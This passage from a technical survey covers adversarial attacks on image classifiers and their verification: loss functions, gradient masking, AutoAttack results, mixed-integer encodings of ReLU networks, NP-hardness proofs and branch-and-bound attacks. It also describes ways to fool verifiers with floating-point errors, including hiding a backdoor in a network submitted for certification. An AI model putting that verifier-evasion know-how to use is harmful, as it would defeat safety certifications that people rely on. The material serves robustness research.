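Attacks can also stop too early. Liang and colleagues ran Auto-PGD and FAB well past their default limits on 173 images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The best result often came after the default limit, and how long it took varied widely between images. Their own solver instead checks whether any small move would still improve the result, but it can take about ten times as long as Auto-PGD on the fixed-budget problem.

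*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) reports that updating the image with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each coordinate, often finds adversarial examples faster than ordinary gradient descent. It also reports that clipping can interfere with some gradient methods.

### The choice of loss

Cross-entropy is a poor guide when the network is very confident. Its gradient is

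> ∇CE = −(1 − p_y)·∇z_y + Σ p_i·∇z_i

where z is a class score, p is a probability and the sum is over the wrong classes. If p_y is nearly 1, every term is nearly zero. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 has this effect on almost any network without changing a single label, so a network can look robust just because its scores are large.

The margin avoids this problem because it contains no probabilities, but it still grows with the scores. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

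> DLR = −margin / (highest score − third-highest score)

A cat picture with scores of 5.1 for cat, 3.9 for dog and 0.2 for truck has a DLR of −1.2/4.9, or −0.24. Multiplying every score by 1,000 does not change the DLR.

Across the 43 networks, the choice of loss mattered more than the step-size rule. With the best fixed-step PGD, average robust accuracy was 54.84% for cross-entropy, 50.42% for the margin loss and 50.47% for DLR. With Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD, it was 54.00%, 49.46% and 48.53%, respectively.

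No single loss works best in every case. On ImageNet-100 with an L2 budget of 4.7, Liang and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 42.44% using the cross-entropy loss and 44.06% using the margin loss. Robust accuracy fell to 40.86% when they counted an image as broken if either attack succeeded.

Aiming at one wrong class at a time also helps. An untargeted attack on the margin pushes towards whichever wrong class is currently closest, even if no perturbation within the budget can make the model predict it. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Croce and Hein's DLR attack did better in 35 of 36 cases when it tried nine target classes in turn. For one network, robust accuracy fell from 48.41% to 35.93%.

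### Rounding errors in the gradient

PGD uses only the gradient's sign or direction, so a tiny gradient is a problem only because computers have limited precision and can round small terms to zero. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* that e^(−λ) rounds to zero when λ exceeds about 16.6 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103 in 32-bit and 744 in 64-bit.

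Rounding can distort the gradient well before that. If the correct class's score exceeds that of its only serious rival by 20, the rival's probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which a 32-bit number can store. But 1 minus that probability rounds to exactly 1, so the term that should lower the correct class's score becomes zero, while the term that raises the rival's score remains.

To fix this, Yu and colleagues rescale the scores before computing cross-entropy. They divide the scores by the gap between the two highest and multiply by a factor that they recompute at every step to keep the relative error small. Against neural level sets, a CIFAR-10 defence, 100 steps of PGD with ordinary cross-entropy reduced accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.12%. The same number of steps reduced it to 40.12% with the rescaled loss and 40.07% with the margin loss.

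On the other CIFAR-10 networks tested under L∞, rescaling lowered robust accuracy by only 0.6 to 3.2 points. Rounding may not be the main reason for these smaller drops, because rescaling also changes how much weight the loss gives to each rival class. Attacks using the rescaled loss can still miss adversarial examples. One adversarially trained network had 47.05% robust accuracy under the rescaled loss, but 39.76% under a stronger combination of attacks.

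### Gradient masking

A defence causes gradient masking if it deprives attackers of useful gradients without removing the adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) distinguishes three causes. A step with no usable slope, such as rounding the input, shatters the gradient. Randomness in the network or its input makes the gradient change between runs. Long chains of computation can make the gradient explode or vanish.

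An attacker can often work around the masking. Against networks with random components, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each point before taking a step. One such defence had a reported robust accuracy of 52.8%, and their attacks reduced it to 26.3%.

Researchers commonly look for five warning signs of masking:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks without access to the gradient do better than attacks with it.
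- Attacks with an unlimited budget sometimes fail.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not increase the attack's success.

Any of these signs suggests that the attack is failing. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that some networks with masked gradients show none of them, so passing the checklist does not prove that a network is robust.

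### Why researchers combine attacks

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced together with Auto-PGD, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy,
- Auto-PGD with DLR, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn,
- FAB, also aimed at nine wrong classes,
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's scores but no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four fail, so each added attack can only tighten the upper bound on robust accuracy. Four of the networks they tested show how much a single attack can miss:

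| Robust accuracy (%) | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, first defence | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| CIFAR-10, second defence | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| CIFAR-10, neural level sets | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 89.62 |

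FAB found no adversarial examples for the second defence, whose ordinary accuracy was also 79.28%. Square Attack did best on that defence and on the MNIST network, although it is usually the weakest of the four on CIFAR-10. The attacks succeed on different images, so all four together did better on the second defence than any one alone.

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 48 of 49 networks without random components. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 of them and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining network, the original evaluation used 180 restarts of 200 steps each and gave 52.81%, while AutoAttack gave 52.84% with far less computation. AutoAttack became a standard test mainly because it is reliable without manual tuning. Croce and Hein present it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

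### Robust, or only hard to search?

A recent experiment shows how easily a failed search can look like robustness. Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning. The network picks a label for each image and gets a reward of 1 if the label is right. To encourage exploration, the label was a random choice half the time. They compared the result with a network of the same design that they had trained in the usual way:

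| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.74 | 88.50 |
| PGD, L2 budget 7.0 | 5.00 | 55.77 |
| PGD, L∞ budget 8/255 | 13.35 | 15.76 |
| PGD, L∞ budget 16/255 | 0.29 | 4.18 |
| AutoAttack, after its first attack | 15.42 | 16.71 |
| AutoAttack, after its last attack | 11.6 | 11.96 |
| Examples made for the ordinary network, L2 budget 7.0 | 5.81 | 8.29 |
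| Examples made for the reinforcement-learning network, L2 budget 7.0 | 48.45 | 48.84 |

Reinforcement learning seems to make the network eleven times as robust to PGD with an L2 budget. Zou and colleagues traced the difference to the gradients. In the ordinary network, successive gradients pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. In the network trained with reinforcement learning, the similarity was about −0.2, so successive steps partly cancelled each other out.

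Perturbations made for the ordinary network reduced the accuracy of the network trained with reinforcement learning to 8.29%, while a direct attack with the same budget reduced it only to 48.84%. Zou and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone makes adversarial examples harder to find but does not remove them.

Comparing the L2 and L∞ results gives an even stronger check. Changing all 3,072 numbers by at most 16/255 gives a perturbation an L2 size of at most 3.48, so every adversarial example from the L∞ attack in the fourth row is also within an L2 budget of 3.5. At that budget, L2 PGD left the reinforcement-learning network with an accuracy of 65.52%, but the L∞ results show that its true robust accuracy is at most 4.18%.

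The L2 attack was probably failing on other networks as well. At an L2 budget of 7.0, fourteen times the usual 0.5, an ordinary ResNet-18 was still 46% accurate, and a pretrained one was 68% accurate. Zou and colleagues attribute this to the architecture. A failed search is more likely, since Salvatore and colleagues used stronger attacks and measured 0% accuracy for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

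Zou and colleagues give AutoAttack's budget as 7.0 but do not state the norm, and the ordinary network scores higher under AutoAttack than under PGD with a nominally equal budget. The two tests probably allowed different perturbations, so one can compare networks within a row but not results from different rows. In the AutoAttack rows, reinforcement learning made almost no difference.

Reinforcement learning looked more useful when combined with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the combined method kept 32.41% accuracy after AutoAttack's last attack, compared with 19.55% for adversarial training alone. It also led by 38.49% to 25.08% under L∞ PGD at 8/255, so this gain does not depend on the faulty L2 test. On CIFAR-100, it led by only 15.14% to 13.95% after AutoAttack's last attack.

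## Encoding the network as a mixed-integer program

A failed gradient attack does not prove that an image is robust. To find out, one can rewrite the network as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints with a 0-or-1 variable for each unstable ReLU. A general-purpose solver such as Gurobi or CPLEX can then search for the best perturbation. If the solver finishes, its answer is exact apart from rounding errors.

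### From a ReLU to linear constraints

Fully connected layers, convolutions and average pooling compute weighted sums, so they can be written directly as linear equations. The ReLU is harder to encode. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, write a unit's input z as y − s, where y is the ReLU's output and y and s are both nonnegative. These constraints don't determine y. If z is −0.4, the correct solution is y = 0 and s = 0.4, but y = 1 and s = 1.4 also fits. Ruling out the wrong solutions requires at least one of y and s to be zero, and linear constraints alone can't express that either-or condition.

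A binary variable a can. Suppose z always lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. The constraints are

> y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l·(1 − a),  a ∈ {0, 1}

If a = 0, the third constraint becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0. The second then requires z ≤ 0, and the fourth becomes y ≤ z − l, which always holds because z is at least l. If a = 1, the fourth constraint becomes y ≤ z, so y = z. The first then requires z ≥ 0, and the third becomes y ≤ u, which always holds. When z = 0, both values of a are allowed and give the same output. The constraints therefore hold exactly when y = max(0, z).

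Researchers call this a big-M encoding because many versions use one large constant M in place of both u and −l. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that the encoding is exact for any valid l and u. If u is too small, the constraint y ≤ u·a excludes inputs the attacker can use, and the solver may certify a fragile image as robust.

### Adding the attacker's goal

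To find the minimum distortion under L∞, we add one variable t for the largest change and solve

> minimise t, subject to −t ≤ x′ⱼ − xⱼ ≤ t for every pixel j

Here x is the original image and x′ the perturbed one. For L1, each pixel gets its own variable:

> minimise d₁ + d₂ + …, subject to −dⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ − xⱼ ≤ dⱼ for every pixel j

Neither version needs additional binary variables. L2 doesn't either, but its objective is quadratic, so it requires a different type of solver. Limiting the number of changed pixels does require a binary variable for each pixel, to record whether it has changed.

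The program must also require the network to misclassify x′. If the attacker wants a particular wrong class, we need only one linear constraint, which makes that class's score at least as high as the correct class's score. If any wrong class will do, we can either solve a separate program for each rival class or add a binary variable per rival to select one that must reach the correct class's score. For a fixed budget, we limit every change to ε and minimise the margin instead of the size of the perturbation.

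Fischetti and Jo tried the L1 version on MNIST, using a network with three hidden layers of eight ReLUs and a test accuracy of 93%. For each image, the solver looked for the smallest change that would make the network classify the digit as the one five places further on, so that a 0 was classified as a 5 and a 6 as a 1. The wrong digit's output also had to be at least 20% larger than any other. This condition adds only one linear constraint per competing digit to a mixed-integer program, whereas a gradient attack would need a specially designed loss.

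Changing two or three well-chosen pixels was often enough. Under the L1 norm, changing one pixel by 0.9 counts the same as changing nine pixels by 0.1 each, so the solver concentrates the change where it has the most effect. When Fischetti and Jo limited each pixel's change to 0.2, more pixels had to change. These solutions are optimal for the conditions Fischetti and Jo set, but they are not minimum distortions, because the fixed target and the 20% lead can each force a larger change than altering the label requires.

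Fischetti and Jo say that the solver fools the network by "overfitting" it. They mean that the solver adapts an input to the weaknesses of one network, not that the network overfitted its training data.

### A worked example

A network with one input and three ReLUs shows how the exact search avoids a gradient trap. Let the margin be

> f(x) = 2 − max(0, x + 1) + 2·max(0, x − 0.5) − 7·max(0, −x − 0.4)

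The original input is 0 and the budget is 1, so x can be anything from −1 to 1.

At x = 0, the margin is 1 and its slope is −1, so gradient descent moves right. At x = 0.5, the second ReLU switches on and the slope becomes +1. Any small move from there raises the margin, so the attack stops at a margin of 0.5 without finding an adversarial example. Descent from a random starting point would succeed 30% of the time, because any start left of −0.4 leads to x = −1.

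For the exact search, we first work out the range of each ReLU's input:

- x + 1 lies between 0 and 2, so the first unit is always on and we can replace it with x + 1.
- x − 0.5 lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so the second unit is unstable.
- −x − 0.4 lies between −1.4 and 0.6, so the third unit is also unstable.

Writing y₂ and y₃ for the outputs of the unstable units, the program is

> minimise 1 − x + 2y₂ − 7y₃, subject to −1 ≤ x ≤ 1

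with these constraints for the second and third units:

> y₂ ≥ 0,  y₂ ≥ x − 0.5,  y₂ ≤ 0.5·a₂,  y₂ ≤ x − 0.5 + 1.5·(1 − a₂)

> y₃ ≥ 0,  y₃ ≥ −x − 0.4,  y₃ ≤ 0.6·a₃,  y₃ ≤ −x − 0.4 + 1.4·(1 − a₃)

There are four combinations of a₂ and a₃, but we don't need to try them all. Suppose the third unit is off (a₃ = 0). Then y₃ is 0 and x is at least −0.4. We relax a₂, letting it take any value between 0 and 1. A smaller y₂ lowers the objective, so y₂ equals the larger of 0 and x − 0.5, and the minimum is 0.5 at x = 0.5, the point where gradient descent got stuck. Since this lower bound on the objective is positive, no adversarial example exists with the third unit off, and we can discard both combinations with a₃ = 0.

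If the third unit is on (a₃ = 1), x is at most −0.4, the second unit is off, and the objective becomes 3.8 + 6x. Its minimum, −2.2 at x = −1, is the worst margin within the budget.

The same two cases give the minimum distortion. When the third unit is off, the margin never reaches zero. When it is on, 3.8 + 6x ≤ 0 requires x ≤ −0.633, so the minimum distortion is about 0.633.

### Why tight bounds matter

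The quality of l and u determines how much the solver has to search. Suppose we reduce the budget to 0.6, just below the minimum distortion. The true worst margin is then 0.2, at x = −0.6. We can try to prove that the input is safe without splitting into cases:

| Method | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −1.0 |
| Relaxation with M = 10 for every unstable unit | −34.1 |
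| Relaxation with the exact l and u | 0.2 |

Only the last bound proves that the input is safe. With M = 10, the relaxation lets the third ReLU output 5.1 when its input is 0.2, so the solver must split that unit into its on and off cases. Justin and colleagues say that the strength of a program's relaxation often predicts its difficulty better than the number of variables or constraints does.

Interval arithmetic finds l and u with the least computation. It computes each unit's range by assuming its inputs can each take their worst value independently. In the example, it lets the first ReLU output 1.6, which requires x = 0.6, while the third outputs 0.2, which requires x = −0.6. Since x can't have both values, the bound is too low. In a deep network, these errors build up from layer to layer.

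A slower method minimises and maximises each unit's input subject to the constraints of all the earlier layers. Fischetti and Jo did this one layer at a time, using a separate mixed-integer program for each bound and reusing the results in later layers. If a program reached its five-minute limit, the bound the solver had proved so far was still valid.

Tightening the bounds first made a large difference even on tiny networks. With 54 hidden ReLUs in five layers and a limit of 300 seconds per image, the solver found a provably optimal solution for 24% of images without tightened bounds and 98% with them. With 70 ReLUs, the figures were 7% and 67%. For networks with 104 or 186 hidden ReLUs, solving took an hour or more.

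Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, extended the method to much larger networks. Their verifier, MIPVerify, first bounds each unit's input with interval arithmetic and solves a linear program for a tighter bound only if the input's sign is still uncertain. If interval arithmetic shows that the input is always negative, the unit always outputs zero, so a tighter bound would be useless. MIPVerify also computes the bounds separately for each image, considering only perturbations within ε.

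They removed these improvements one at a time on an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs and an L∞ budget of 0.1:

| Version of MIPVerify | Computing bounds (s per image) | Solving (s per image) | Total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 |
| No interval arithmetic before the linear programs | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 |
| Bounds cover all possible images, not just those within ε | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 |
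| Same constant M for u and −l | 4,465.11 | 133.03 | 4,598.15 |

The third row leaves out 3,593 seconds for computing the reusable bounds once.

Using separate constants for u and −l made by far the largest difference. Suppose a unit's input ranges from −0.1 to 10. When the input is zero, the true output is zero. A relaxation with the correct l and u allows an output of at most 0.1 × 10 / 10.1, or about 0.099. With M = 10 in place of both constants, it allows up to 5. Most of the 4,600 seconds went into computing bounds, presumably because loose constraints in early layers left many more units to work on in later layers.

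Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) had compared their solver, *Reluplex*, with mixed-integer programs that used the same very large M for every ReLU. They found such encodings practical only for very small networks. The results of Tjeng and colleagues suggest that much of that difficulty came from the encoding.

### Stable units and training

If a ReLU stays on or stays off for every perturbation within ε, it needs no binary variable. The number of unstable ReLUs therefore matters more than the size of the network, and it depends heavily on training. Tjeng and colleagues measured both, along with the average number of the nine rival classes that the bounds ruled out:

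| Network | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Rivals ruled out | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Small convolutional, adversarial training | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 135.7 |
| Large convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46.3 |
| One hidden layer, certified training by another method | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312.4 |
| Residual network for CIFAR-10, certified training | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.9 | 15.2 |

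The first four networks classify MNIST digits under a budget of 0.1, and the last has a budget of 8/255. Certified training minimises a provable upper bound on the worst loss within ε. The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but the adversarially trained one has 4.5 times as many unstable ReLUs and takes nearly 40 times as long to verify.

The residual network seems to break this pattern, since it has the most unstable ReLUs but takes little time. It misclassifies 73% of CIFAR-10 test images without any attack, and these images probably lower the average time because they require hardly any search. The result shows that MIPVerify can handle more than 100,000 ReLUs in a network trained to be easy to verify, but not that it can do so in an accurate network trained in the ordinary way.

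For the small network with certified training, the solver settled more than 95% of images without splitting any ReLUs. Tjeng and colleagues found adversarial examples for 4.38% of test images, including some that PGD had missed, and proved that the rest were robust. This took about ten hours on eight processors. But the network's stability depended closely on the budget it was trained for, and the number of unstable ReLUs rose sharply once the budget exceeded 0.102.

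Removing small weights can also make a network easier to verify. In the network with one hidden layer, Tjeng and colleagues set 80% of the first layer's weights and 25% of the second's to zero. Test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, while the average verification time fell from 312 to 70 seconds. The share of images on which the solver timed out fell from 16% to 3%.

Even after such improvements, finding exact minimum distortions takes a lot of computation. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) compared MIPVerify with gradient attacks on about 2,300 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using networks with 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. The experiments took about 45,000 processor-core hours. On average, MIPVerify didn't prove its answer optimal for 12% of the MNIST images and 16% of the CIFAR-10 images.

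### Hard in the worst case

Some networks will probably remain hard to attack exactly under any encoding. Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to check whether a ReLU network can map an input satisfying given linear constraints to an output satisfying given linear constraints. Marro and Lombardi proved that the problem remains NP-complete in the special case of finding an adversarial example within ε.

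A problem is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly, as an adversarial example can. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be efficiently translated into it. A method that quickly solved every case of an NP-complete problem could therefore be used to solve every problem in NP quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

Marro and Lombardi translate a standard NP-complete problem called 3SAT. It asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each of which has the form "A or B or not C". In outline, the translation works like this:

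1. Each variable becomes one input to the network. All the inputs start at 1/2, and the L∞ budget is 1/2, so the attacker can set each input anywhere from 0 to 1. Values above 1/2 count as true.

2. ReLUs round each input to 0 or 1. The function (max(0, x − 1/2) − max(0, x − 1/2 − μ)) / μ is 0 up to 1/2 and 1 from 1/2 + μ onwards. If the inputs have finite precision and μ is the smallest gap between them, no input falls in between.

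3. More ReLUs evaluate the clauses. If t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the rounded values in a clause, 1 − max(0, 1 − t₁ − t₂ − t₃) is 1 when at least one of them is true and 0 otherwise. For "not C", the network uses 1 minus the value of C.

4. For m clauses, max(0, c₁ + … + cₘ − m + 1) is 1 only if every clause has the value 1.

5. The network gives the starting point label 0. It gives any other input label 1 if all the clauses are true, and label 0 if not.

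An adversarial example therefore exists exactly when some choice of values satisfies the formula. Step 3 uses a slightly different construction from the one in the paper, but the argument is the same.

The earlier proof by Katz and colleagues has a small error where it restricts the inputs to values near 0 or 1. For a tiny number τ, it requires max(0, τ − x) + max(0, x − 1 + τ) to lie between 0 and τ. This also permits x = 0.5, where both terms are zero. Requiring the sum to equal τ would fix this, because only x = 0 and x = 1 satisfy that condition.

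Marro and Lombardi also showed that training a robust network is harder than attacking one in the worst case, even for a single input, because the trainer must find weights that withstand every perturbation, while an attacker needs only one perturbation that works. The trainer's problem is in the class Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe contains harder problems than NP. Proving that an input is robust is coNP-complete, which means that the opposite question, whether an adversarial perturbation exists, is NP-complete.

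These results don't show how hard a typical trained network is to analyze. Marro and Lombardi point out that their proofs use networks constructed to make the translation work, regardless of how likely training is to produce them. Katz and colleagues proved several safety properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, and found that their solver could ignore many of the ReLUs. The certified MNIST network was also an easy case, since most images required no splitting.

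An attack that takes little compute can still find a perturbation close to the smallest one, even if finding the smallest is hard. An attack that always found perturbations 2% larger than necessary would not solve the exact problem, but it would be good enough for most purposes.

### When the solver is wrong

A mixed-integer program describes a network that computes with exact real numbers, but actual networks and most solvers round their results. Rounding makes a sum depend on the order in which the computer adds the terms, so the solver's version of the network can differ slightly from the one that classifies images.

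Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this difference to find adversarial examples that MIPVerify had ruled out. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust, with a worst margin within ε barely above zero. They used the solver to find a perturbed image with almost that margin, then added random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to small patches of pixels and kept those that lowered the margin in the software that ran the network.

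They tried this on 32 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with five ways of computing convolutions, for a total of 320 cases. They found an adversarial example in 82 cases, 16 for MNIST and 66 for CIFAR-10. The most vulnerable software used the Winograd algorithm, which is faster than the others but less precise. With this software, their attack succeeded on 25 of the 32 CIFAR-10 images.

Jia and Rinard deliberately chose images at the edge of what the verifier could prove, so the 82 cases don't mean that a quarter of ordinary proofs are wrong. For a typical network, an error of this size would hardly change the measured minimum distortion. But it invalidates a guarantee against an attacker who can choose the original image. Jia and Rinard warn that proving robustness for a slightly larger ε isn't a guaranteed remedy, because the error can be much larger in some networks.

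In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues built networks that can cause rounding errors in the solver. One neuron adds a huge number ω, subtracts it and then adds 1, which gives 1 when done in that order. But if the solver computes ω + 1 − ω in 64-bit arithmetic with ω = 2⁵⁴, rounding removes the 1 and the result is 0. The solver then treats part of the network as permanently switched off.

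They tested 500 values of another weight with 17 values of ω, from 2⁵⁴ to 2⁷⁰. An adversarial example existed in every case, but MIPVerify reported none, whether it used Gurobi, CPLEX or the open-source solver GLPK. A weight of 2⁵⁴ would be easy to notice, so they also spread it over 20 or 50 layers. With 20 layers, the typical weight is only 2^2.7, or about 6.5. With this version, MIPVerify still missed the adversarial examples with all three solvers, in every case for larger ω and in at least 92% of cases at 2⁵⁴. An attacker could use such a switch to hide a backdoor in a network before submitting it for certification.

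These errors can completely change a network's behaviour, unlike the rounding errors that Jia and Rinard exploited, but someone has to build the network for that purpose. Zombori and colleagues found that adding a tiny perturbation to the weights defeats their attack, though they expect that other numerical attacks are possible. More general remedies have drawbacks. Exact solvers that use fractions are slow, and their proofs apply only to networks that also compute exactly. Solvers that round every bound in the safe direction are more practical, but they must account for the software that runs the network. A network that uses only a limited set of values, such as multiples of a fixed step, can avoid the mismatch, but researchers know less about training and verifying such networks.

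Programming mistakes can also produce false proofs. *FocusBranch* (2026) reports that auto_LiRPA, a widely used program for computing bounds, marked some inputs as robust even though other methods had found adversarial examples for them. The paper attributes the errors to the implementation, not the underlying method.

### Formulations in 2025 and 2026

Much of this work still starts from the big-M encoding, and *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) describes the mixed-integer formulation as the root of many verification algorithms. Relaxing the binary variables and then eliminating them gives the Planet relaxation, which represents each unstable ReLU by a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Many verifiers use this relaxation.

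For one ReLU, this triangle is the tightest relaxation if we know only the range of z. If we also know the ranges of the inputs that make up z, we can find a tighter one. Suppose z = x₁ + x₂ − 1, where x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, so z lies between −1 and 1. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, z is zero and the ReLU outputs 0, but the triangle allows any output up to 0.5. The tightest relaxation in terms of x₁ and x₂ allows only 0 there.

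*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a tighter, extended formulation that uses additional variables to model the ReLU's on and off cases. In the simplest version, every input to the ReLU gets one copy for each case. The extra variables make each relaxation slower to solve, so the tighter formulation can take longer overall.

Much recent work therefore keeps the big-M encoding and tries to improve its constants. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) says that whether such problems are tractable depends on the size of these constants. According to *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026), solvers usually combine several ways of tightening them, and the computationally intensive methods work better when interval arithmetic provides good initial bounds.

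Any image within the budget gives the solver a valid starting solution, because running the network on it determines all the other variables. Fischetti and Jo suggested starting the solver from the results of gradient attacks to refine them, and *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) studies when warm starts of this general kind could help a verifier. *FormuEvo* (2026) uses a large language model to search for formulations that are faster to solve, with the minimum L1 distortion as one of its test problems.

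General-purpose solvers are no longer the best tool for most verification problems. *FocusBranch* tested one such solver, Gurobi, on attacks that could change between three and six pixels by any amount. Gurobi proved robustness in some cases for fully connected networks but in none for convolutional networks, while a specialised branch-and-bound method handled both types. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* reports that all the top tools in recent editions of VNN-COMP, the international competition for neural-network verifiers, combine branch and bound with fast bound propagation. Bound propagation passes bounds through the network layer by layer without solving a linear program each time.

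## Searching over activation patterns

Branch and bound rules out whole groups of activation patterns by splitting on one ReLU at a time. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu et al., 2020) showed that several earlier verifiers, including Reluplex, are special cases of this method. An attack can search the same tree of cases but has to move through it differently.

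### Splitting one ReLU at a time

The search keeps a list of subproblems, which at first contains only the original problem. It then repeats four steps:

1. Take a subproblem from the list.
2. Choose an unstable ReLU and split the subproblem into two cases, one with the ReLU on and one with it off.
3. Use a relaxation to compute a lower bound on the margin in each case.
4. Discard a case if its bound is positive, and otherwise add it to the list.

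If the list becomes empty, no adversarial example exists within ε. The search also runs the network on candidate inputs, such as the relaxation's solutions, and stops as soon as one has a negative margin. To find the worst margin exactly, the search instead discards any case whose bound is above the lowest margin found so far.

Bunel and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has two inputs, each between −2 and 2. Rewritten as a margin, its output is

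> margin = 5 − max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, −x₁ − x₂)

Each ReLU can output at most 4, so interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 5 − 4 − 4 = −3, which doesn't prove that the margin is positive. Splitting on the first ReLU gives two cases. If it is on, x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 4, so the second ReLU is off and the margin is at least 1. If it is off, the second ReLU outputs at most 4, and the margin is again at least 1. Both bounds are positive, so one split completes the proof. The triangle relaxation would have given a bound of 1 without splitting. A verifier can therefore reduce the number of splits by spending more time on each bound.

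In this example, fixing one ReLU also settled the other. *Learning to Split* (2025) explains that verifiers recompute the ranges of the ReLUs' inputs after each split and no longer branch on any ReLU that has become stable.

A search can split input ranges instead of ReLUs. This works well for networks with a few inputs, but halving the range of every number in a CIFAR-10 image once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. Bunel and colleagues developed a rule for choosing which ReLUs to split because the existing rules for splitting inputs were slow or ineffective on convolutional networks.

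The choice of which ReLU to split matters most near the top of the tree. If the first split barely improves the bounds, the verifier must solve two problems, each about as hard as the original. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) therefore simulates splits and compares their effects before choosing one. *Learning to Split* uses reinforcement learning to choose splits.

*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) looks at the input where the relaxation reaches its lowest margin. If the real network classifies that input correctly, the input is a spurious counterexample, and the relaxation must be too loose there. Suppose one ReLU's input ranges from −2 to 18 and another's from −4 to 4. Their triangle relaxations have areas of 18 and 8, so a rule based on area would split the first ReLU. But if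 their inputs at the spurious counterexample are 8 and 0, the triangles allow outputs of up to 9 and 2, while the true outputs are 8 and 0. The error is at most 1 for the first ReLU and 2 for the second, so splitting the second is more likely to eliminate the counterexample.

### Broad proofs and deep attacks

A proof has to cover every case, so a verifier gains little by following one branch to the bottom while others remain open. It typically splits the case with the lowest bound first, because that case limits what the verifier has proved so far. According to *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2022), this order usually produces a wide, shallow tree, which is poorly suited to finding adversarial examples.

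An attack needs only one input that works. Near the top of the tree, a negative bound is weak evidence that such an input exists, because the relaxation still replaces most of the unstable ReLUs. The bound is certain to be exact only at a leaf, where the search has fixed every ReLU and the remaining problem is a linear program. If no bound is positive, an exhaustive search reaches about a million cases at a depth of 20, while following a single path to that depth takes only 20 splits. But most paths don't lead to an input that works, so the attack needs a way to choose among them.

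### How BaB-Attack works

Zhang and colleagues designed BaB-Attack for inputs that gradient attacks can't break and verifiers can't certify. It first collects a pool of near-misses, which are perturbed images within the budget that the network still classifies correctly, but only by a small margin. The attack finds the first ones using a version of PGD with deliberately varied starting points. It runs each near-miss through the network to get its activation pattern. The pool has a fixed size, and the attack keeps the images with the smallest margins and distinct patterns.

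The attack then works down from the top of the tree by beam search, which keeps only a limited number of cases in each round. It splits on eight ReLUs at once, giving 2⁸ = 256 cases, and computes bounds for all of them in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU). The bounds come from α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier based on bound propagation. The attack discards every case with a positive bound and draws a random selection from the rest. The chance of drawing a case increases with

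> exp(−0.1 · bound)

so the attack prefers a case with a bound of −11 to one with a bound of −1 by a factor of about 2.7. It splits each chosen case on eight more ReLUs, and so on. Each round takes the search eight levels deeper, but the cases it leaves behind may contain adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues note that returning to those cases would make the search complete in principle, though usually far too slow.

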